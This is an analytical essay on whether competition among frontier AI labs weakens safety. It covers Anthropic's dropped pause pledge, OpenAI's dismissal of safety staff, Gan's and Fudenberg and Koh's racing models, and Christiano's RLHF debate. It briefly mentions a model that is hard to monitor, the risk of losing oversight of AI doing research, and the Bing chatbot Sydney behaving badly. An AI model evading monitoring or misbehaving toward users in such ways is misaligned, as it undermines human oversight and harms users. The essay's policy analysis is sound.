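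Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause. Under the first version, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

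The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds requirements that the company publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, have outsiders review the reports in certain circumstances, and grade its own progress toward public but nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic relaxed its safety promise because of the effects it expected competition to have. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the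 pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But the policy says this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its staff had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. By the time longer studies ended, stronger models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for a model's trained parameters as "currently not possible".

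Some of these are changed beliefs and would apply even to a lab without rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision and joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake in the first place, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

But these reasons don't fully explain why the company gave up the promise to pause. A cautious company could still pause when tests are ambiguous, or wait until adequate security is possible. Waiting is unattractive mainly because rivals would move ahead and because investors and customers expect new models. Competition is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, along with a growing lab's financial commitments. The company itself names competition as a cause, which makes this the clearest case in the labs' record of competition weakening a safety commitment.

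Anthropic's promise to pause was going to matter at higher levels of capability, and the company is now close to one of them. The latest version of its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been and automated research is plausibly a substantial reason. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up. Anthropic could still seem to have given up very little, since it had never had to pause and reports that in May 2025 it met the safeguards required for its models on its own and at a reasonable cost.

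At this threshold, the policy recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish the results. This program is substantial, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommended standard first.

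Part of the policy offers a test of the company's explanation. Anthropic says it has made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. If rivals adopted the stricter standard and Anthropic then did too, competition would look like the real obstacle. If Anthropic found new reasons not to, growth or changed beliefs would look more important. Its internal estimates of how long a pause would last and how much revenue it would lose would also help, although no company is likely to publish them.

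### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. A week later, the three made the dispute public by publishing a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

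ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, but it did not describe them.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects the former employees' differing accounts of their firing. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked them to. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored,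 believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. That denial suggests how competition could have played a part. Information about how a model works is useful to rivals, so a lab in a race has more reason to punish people who share it, even with safety evaluators. But any company would fire employees who had really mishandled valuable secrets, and it would have to protect some of those secrets even without a close rival.

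Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. The investigation's written findings would help most. It would also help to know whether METR received anything beyond what its agreement with OpenAI allowed, and whether OpenAI had treated similar violations by product staff as harshly. Until such evidence appears, the dismissals shouldn't count for much as evidence either way.

The firings' effect on other employees matters even if OpenAI was within its rights. The letter argued that the abrupt firings were making colleagues afraid to speak up, which could reduce safety effort even if budgets stayed the same. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. In November the company named METR among its outside assessors, so that work had not ended.

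### Safeguards that cost something

Competition does not always lead labs to cut safety effort, and some have accepted disadvantages that their rivals avoided. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years, which Altman said needed more safety tests, and released it about three weeks later. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra after the Hugging Face attack took compute away from its most advanced models.

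Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are a less dramatic but perhaps more important case, because they lasted. To meet its own written policy, the company built classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It has kept them in a competitive market, apparently without a serious loss of business. Anthropic reports that some other companies later adopted similar ones.

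The best-measured example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on October 23, 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

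Moonshot did this in a crowded part of the market, where developers advertise their test scores and users can switch models for free. It also did so before publishing the model's weights, which makes sense because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or add safeguards to copies that other people already have.

The lab made a real sacrifice but probably lost little by it. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026). Few paying customers choose a model for its ability to attack computers, and a reputation for helping criminals could bring trouble from governments. The model is also far better at hacking than the one it replaced, so a lab can spend more on safety and still release a more dangerous model.

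Most of these cases involve hacking or weapons, where people could trace the harm to a particular model within days or weeks. They fit the idea that labs are more careful about accidents they would be blamed for. They are weaker evidence about how labs treat slower or shared dangers, such as losing the ability to oversee AI systems that do most of a lab's research.

The Future of Life Institute's independent ratings cover AI companies' safety practices broadly but not in depth. Between its December 2024 and December 2025 indexes, OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and Anthropic from a C to a C+. All three were competing harder by the end of that year, so competition did not prevent some improvement.

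But the institute changed its criteria between editions, and it relies heavily on what companies publish, so a lab can raise its grade by writing a better policy. These grades were also issued before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before the Hugging Face attack. They compare companies with an ideal standard, but measuring the effect of racing would require comparing them with what the same companies would have done with more time.

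Moonshot's next few releases would be a better test. If the lab again removes cyberattack material when another open-weight model is ahead of it, the precaution probably reflects a lasting belief or a fear of punishment. If it stops as soon as the lost points keep it out of first place, competition will have limited how much performance it was willing to give up for safety.

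## How much speed does rivalry add, and what can one lab change?

Labs have good reasons to move fast even without rivals, because customers and investors reward better models. How much a careful lab achieves by slowing down and how much harm a new lab does by joining both depend on how much speed rivalry adds. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives an unusually explicit answer using a model in which three labs race through the most dangerous stretch of AI development. The other evidence comes from episodes in which one lab's release changed what another did. Both kinds of evidence depend on how fast these labs would have gone without one another, which nobody has observed.

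### The parts of Gan's model

The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three labs has its own compute, which doubles every six months whatever the lab does. A lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research, chooses a fixed share x for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Gan treats 50 percent as the full-speed value of x, and at that speed the takeoff lasts 18 months.

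Capability research speeds up with the square root of the compute it gets, so a lab needs four times the compute to double its pace. Better models also do more of the research themselves. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. If x is in percent, Gan's equations give the length of the period in months as

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

Cutting x from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only about four months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

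Using a model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it lasts, and each step to a stronger model adds a danger of its own. Safety research reduces both:

hazard = (danger of using the current model + danger of advancing × pace) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 percent. If the total hazard over the whole period is H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75 percent.

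Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also lengthens exposure to each model. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much H falls if development takes one month longer. A V of 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01. If safety research taught the labs nothing, V would be negative, because delay would only prolong the danger. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

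The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A lab that arrives at time T wins it with probability

p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The prize is half of what the labs have at stake (π = 0.5), and the labs share the other half equally whoever wins. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything at stake.

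### When a lab accepts another month of delay

If N labs are level and one arrives a month later, it loses r, the monthly discount rate, because it waits longer for its payoff. Its chance of winning also falls by κ × 1/N × (1 − 1/N), which is 1.7 percentage points with three labs. This lower chance reduces the lab's total expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 percent.

In return, the world becomes a little safer. But this lab's development accounts for only one Nth of the total hazard, so its own delay lowers the total by only V/N. It accepts the delay if

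V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying both sides by N, if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs delay together. Nobody's odds of winning change, the hazard falls by the full V, and the only cost is the wait. The labs as a group therefore accept another month whenever

V ≥ r

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month. Three racing labs then require a V of 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the 0.25 percent needed under a common rule. Of the 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the hazard externality (each lab ignores two-thirds of the danger that its speed adds), and the remaining 7.5 from the contest.

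At full speed V is exactly 8.3 percent, so no lab gains by slowing down further. If all three delayed by a month, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

| Situation | Compute in capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
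| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in this table is the one that would be best for the labs, since Gan leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. The rule almost stops capability research for years while compute and safety knowledge build up. A country with foreign rivals may not have that long. In the companion paper, Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. A common rule that can delay arrival by only 12 months removes 28 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

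Each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and ignores a larger part of the danger it creates. A lab will wait another month only if V is at least 5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues got a similar result by splitting a fixed pool of resources among the labs, but in Gan's model each lab brings its own compute, which is closer to what happened when xAI entered.

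That result assumes that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds as much danger as the others, labs may put a smaller share of their compute into research as the field grows. Total risk still rises with each additional lab in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

In this model, labs also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old speed, but labs would speed up until it was 66 percent. A careful lab that gives its safety methods to its rivals therefore still helps, but less than it would if they kept their old pace. A legal requirement to spend 25 percent of compute on safety would lower the racing risk to 54 percent, and labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research.

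### If only one lab slows down

Gan then has one lab commit to a slower pace and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only this lab slows down | Risk if every lab follows the same rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab acting alone achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what a common rule would. In the most extreme case, the risk falls by 18 points. About 14 of those points, by Gan's formulas, come from the restrained lab no longer doing anything very dangerous itself, and only about 4 come from its rivals slowing down.

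Even that small response from rivals depends on the size of the prize. When one lab drops back, the other two are more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from extra speed. With a smaller prize, they could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so the model gives little reason to hope that rivals will follow a good example for commercial reasons. It leaves out the other ways Amodei expects a careful lab to influence rivals, such as recruitment and regulation.

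Restraint also leaves the lab itself much worse off. At 0.06 percent, it arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. Under Gan's assumptions, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though the world is safer, while each rival's more than doubles. The restrained lab's investors bear that loss, and most of the private benefit goes to its competitors.

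Still, 27 percent of the possible risk reduction is not trivial. Someone who puts great weight on avoiding a catastrophe might well think reducing the risk from 75 to 57 percent is worth giving up a company's prospects. The result suggests that voluntary restraint is a poor substitute for a common rule, but not that it is pointless.

### Why instant publication would end the race

In another version of the model, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so none of them can improve its odds of winning by working faster.

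The hazard externality also disappears. With three labs, each lab's research now advances all three, but only a third as much as if they all made the same effort. The lab adds a third of the extra danger and gets a third of the time saved. It therefore weighs danger against delay in the same proportion as the whole industry would, and accepts another month whenever V is at least r. The labs choose the same slow pace without enforcement as they would under a common rule.

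Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learned how far ahead their rivals were without learning how to catch up. In Gan's analysis, labs share the methods themselves, so no lab is ahead. Benchmark scores show labs how far ahead their rivals are, while full publication would show them how to catch up.

Labs rarely publish this completely. If a lab waits four months to publish, about as long as the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, the head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 1.35 under Gan's value of κ. Private research would restore the incentive to hurry, and foreign labs could read whatever the domestic ones published. The model also excludes misuse, such as criminals using the published findings.

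### What the assumptions contribute

Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points rather than 69.

The model stops working as intended when the risk is below about 12 percent. A month of delay then prevents so little harm that labs would go faster than Gan's full speed even without a prize for the winner. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The risk during a very fast takeoff should be higher than such general estimates, but a reader who agrees with the median researcher can't learn much about the contest from the model's figures.

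Gan also assumed the speed of the race. Gan supposed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the κ that would make them do so, without using market data to estimate how much a head start is worth. Impatience and the hazard externality explained only 0.75 percentage points of the required 8.3, so Gan attributed the other 7.5 to the contest. Any other reason for labs to hurry therefore counts as part of the contest.

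Revenue and debt could plausibly push a lab to go faster even without rivals. In Gan's model, labs earn nothing during the takeoff period that affects their decisions, and they have no loans to repay. With only one lab (N = 1), the formula for racing labs becomes V ≥ r, so a monopolist would go as slowly as labs under a common rule. It is hard to believe that OpenAI without competitors would have put 0.06 percent of its compute into capability research while customers were asking for better models.

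If investors were impatient enough to discount the future by 2.75 percent a month, or about 39 percent a year, three labs would race at full speed even if the prize went to one of them at random. That rate is high, but investors in risky young companies often hope for similar returns. If equally impatient labs chose a common rule, they would still put only about 3 percent of compute into capability research, and the risk would fall to 33 percent. So labs would go more slowly under a common rule than separately even without a strong contest, but the contest explains most of their speed only if it is strong.

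Even within the model, the contest's share of the effect depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the risk under the common rule. If the labs first start counting all of the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders, or 44 percent when the risk at full speed is 25 percent.

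This happens because the two causes multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reason to hurry, so removing either cause weakens the other. Gan's results are weaker evidence for any particular estimate of how much speed rivalry adds than for the claim that a common rule could achieve much more than one lab can.

### Google after ChatGPT

The best-known case of one lab hurrying another is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disrupted the work of numerous groups to respond. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

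Pichai later said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He said the product still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google. If he was right, OpenAI brought popular chatbots forward by months rather than years. Google already had the knowledge to build one, since it had invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models.

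But Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready, and Google had a business reason to wait. Grant and Metz quote the worry that users who get a perfect answer to every question won't click on any ads. A company with a very profitable product gains less than a newcomer does from a new product that may replace it. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept finding problems to fix for much longer than a few months.

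Rivalry probably did add speed here, because it gave Google more to lose by waiting. It is less clear how much it sped up the development of more capable models. A company can release a chatbot earlier without having invented it earlier, and most of the effect on later models would have come through the money that ChatGPT's success attracted.

The reassignment of Trust and Safety staff could be evidence of less safety effort or of more safety work on the new products. Goldman recalls that Google's AI search summaries later told users to eat glue and rocks, but this doesn't settle the question, because it happened well over a year after ChatGPT came out and Google had had some time to test the summaries.

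### Releases after DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a week before Nvidia's shares fell. Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year. Two days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, the first reasoning model that people could use in ChatGPT without paying.

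R1 doesn't seem to have changed o3-mini's release date, because Altman had announced on January 17 that the model would come out in about two weeks, and it did. R1 may have influenced the decision to offer free access, which Altman announced on January 23, after R1's release. Alibaba's decision to release its model on a national holiday more strongly suggests haste, though its engineers must have trained the model before they had seen R1.

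Frontier labs release models so often that some release will follow almost any event within two weeks. A lab's schedule from before the event is therefore much better evidence of whether rivalry sped up a release than the order of the releases. If labs regularly ship ahead of their earlier schedules after a rival's success, and otherwise don't, rivalry is probably speeding up their releases.

OpenAI declared its own "code red" on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and for delays to other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. The surge would improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025).

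Goldman reports that Altman also promised in the memo to release a new reasoning model the following week, and said it had already beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must have been developing the model long before Gemini 3 came out, so the memo could have brought its release forward by only days or weeks.

Moving staff from agents to ChatGPT improves ChatGPT sooner but delays the agents. Many people who worry about AI risk think that autonomous agents are more dangerous than a faster chatbot, so in this case pressure from a rival may have slowed the work that worries them most. The move also delayed income from advertising. OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion at the time, so it would have felt pressure to keep ChatGPT growing even if it had lost no customers to Google.

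Without Gemini 3, OpenAI would probably have released much the same model a little later and moved sooner on agents and advertising. Competition therefore probably changed what OpenAI worked on at least as much as how fast it worked. The labs in Gan's model can't shift their priorities this way, because all of their capability research has the same goal.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

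Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, has tried to calculate how much his work to make AI safer also sped up its development. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to make ChatGPT more helpful and less offensive.

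Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers need to build simple solutions before they can study where these fail, and that other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway because it was useful. In a footnote added later, he guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He estimated that his work had sped up AI by a few days.

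Oliver, his main critic in the comments, thought this was much too low. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He added that only OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared many of the same people, had set up their own RLHF systems.

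Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, even without ChatGPT. He also thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF, citing comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with each method, that showed only modest differences.

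A partial test came within weeks, when Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that became known as Sydney. Commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. It behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable", which would mean that RLHF was what made such a chatbot commercially viable. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it, so we can't determine from this one product which explanation is right.

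The two came closer to agreeing once they discussed amounts. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano accepted that and estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the critic thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and that ChatGPT might have intensified the race.

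The growth of compute provides a check on these figures. If compute grows fivefold a year, permanently raising it by 5 percent means it reaches each later level about a week and a half sooner. For ChatGPT to have brought those levels forward by 12 weeks, it would have had to permanently raise the compute for frontier models by about 45 percent. That no longer seems absurd, given how sharply spending on AI rose after ChatGPT's release.

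On the other hand, training compute has grown at this fivefold rate since 2020, well before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had added a great deal, the trend should have become steeper afterward. Its steadiness supports Christiano's view that the underlying technology matters more than any one product. But the same growth needed much more money every year, and it might have slowed if no product had persuaded investors to pay. The trend alone can't show whether the growth depended on ChatGPT.

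Christiano also objected that his critic's method, applied to every important product and decision, would explain far more investment than there was. Another commenter pointed out that such effects can legitimately add up to more than the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for all of it. The effects of Gan's two causes also add up to more than the total, since removing either one first closes more than half of the gap. So two rival labs can both be right when each says the boom would not have happened without it.

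Nielsen (2025) argues more generally in *ASI existential risk* that techniques for making models do what customers, governments and the media want also make the models more attractive products, so they speed up AI even when their inventors care only about safety. Nielsen doubts that controlling powerful AI would be enough to make it safe, and thinks many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made a disaster more likely, but hopes to be wrong.

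Christiano answered that refusing to make AI useful is a poor way to slow it down, because spending would catch up more suddenly later. He also thought that most of the effective safety work would happen on systems close to being dangerous. He took more seriously the criticism that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all. That criticism applies more to Anthropic than to RLHF, because a frontier lab adds models, customers and a reason for investors to fund its rivals.

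Both sides also suspected that the number of competitors might matter more than a one-time gain of a few weeks. A company that joins the race can affect everyone else's pace for years. The critic worried most that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which the critic thought were less careful than the leading labs and would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

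## Can competing labs slow down together?

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. But Gan assumes the rule already exists, and somebody would have to write and enforce it. Labs might slow down together without an enforcer if each could see what the others were doing and expected them to speed up as soon as it did. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when that would be enough.

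### A slow pace with no enforcer

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (developing as fast as possible), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. AI is safe as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety line, the level that safety research can handle. Above the line, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

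Until then, a firm's profit is

profit = e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The constant α is how much its own progress helps it, and β is how much its rival's progress hurts it. Since α is larger than β, profits grow at a rate of α − β when both firms develop at full speed.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above the line, they pause until safety research catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to close the gap, while the leader decides when to stop and wait.

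The simplest case is a hazard λ that is the same at any distance above the line. Pacing instead of racing costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) a year in profit growth and removes the hazard. Both firms therefore prefer pacing to racing forever if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.3 a year, the cutoff is 0.15 a year. At that hazard, firms that race have a 14 percent chance of a disaster in the first year and a 53 percent chance within five years.

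Below the cutoff, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm could do better by racing. Both firms also profit more by racing than they would by slowing down together, so they would turn down an agreement to slow down, and only people outside the firms would want one.

Above the cutoff, pacing can last, but the firms may still race. Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.2, the firms discount future profits at 0.4 a year, and the hazard is 0.2 a year. If the firms start level on the safety line, their expected profits, in multiples of current yearly profit, are:

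| Value to this firm | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm paces forever | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| This firm races forever | 5.0 | 3.3 |

This would be a prisoner's dilemma if the firms had to choose only once, but they can respond to each other. A firm that starts racing would get 5.0 only if its rival never reacted. If the rival immediately starts racing too, the firm gets 3.3, which is less than the 4.0 it would have got if both had kept pacing. Both firms can therefore keep pacing if each will race forever once the other starts.

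Racing can continue at the same hazard because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. If the firms are level and one races, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down. A firm with a small lead can avoid the danger for a while by waiting on the safety line until its rival catches up. Waiting costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth, or 0.25 a year, and avoids a hazard of 0.2. If the rival slowed down too, the firm would get 0.1 of that growth back. So always racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

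In this example, the firms race below 0.15. Above 0.25, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and always racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can happen, because both firms would rather pace but each will do so only if it expects the other to. The incentive to race can be quite small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead races even though slowing down against a rival that never does would reduce its value by only about 1.5 percent.

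In this model, the pacing strategy requires the leader to let its rival catch up, so the leader can't both gain time and keep its lead. Amodei, by contrast, expects a coordinated slowdown to give labs more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The firms can also wait too long to pause, so a plan to go fast now and slow down later can fail even if they trust each other. With the numbers above, two evenly matched firms that are already past the safety line would pause for at most about seven months. If safety research needs longer than that to catch up, they prefer to race forever, because a pause would stop their growth while their existing models remained dangerous.

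When safety research is faster, the firms give up less speed by staying on the safety line. Raising g to 0.8 reduces the lower cutoff from 0.15 to 0.06.

Which region the real labs fall in depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over a decade is a hazard of about 0.01 a year, far inside the racing region. Gan's starting assumption of 75 percent over 18 months averages 0.92 a year, far above both cutoffs. The labs in Gan's model race anyway, partly because each picks its research share once and can't respond to the others.

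The cutoffs could also be higher than in this example because the leading labs' revenue has been growing much faster than 0.3 a year, although part of that growth comes from customers adopting existing models. But Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and executives who also care about the people a disaster would harm, including themselves, would slow down at a lower hazard.

### Models that rivals can't see

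A lab can respond to a rival's progress only after learning of it, and labs use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The model starts to earn money, create danger and become visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag, and its rival can't erase that lead by racing afterward.

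Under their formulas, the numbers from the previous example give these results:

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Pacing can't last |
| 0.16 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5 months |
| 0.18 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 16 months |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 31 months |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Any length |

A lag of a few months matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. With any lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, even at a hazard of 0.30. Transparency can therefore make restraint possible, but the firms may still race if each expects the other to.

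Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking progress inside the labs. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of METR's evidence from them. Evaluators could perhaps publish how fast a lab is progressing without revealing its methods.

The model includes only two firms, and its safety research doesn't depend on having better AI systems to study. If Pachocki is right that alignment and capabilities tend to advance together, slowing capabilities would also slow alignment, and the time gained would be less useful.

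### The letter, the essays and the accord

An earlier public call for a pause failed. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune describes the tools as something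 to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

This modest request probably helped attract signatures, since even people who think the current pace is fine could support it. It had 1,386 by mid-September. Some signatories wanted to go further. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

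Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. The first step is the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent the time on alignment.

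Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. One would expect this from firms that would like to slow down but won't go first, and also from executives who want to look responsible and doubt that anyone will hold them to it.

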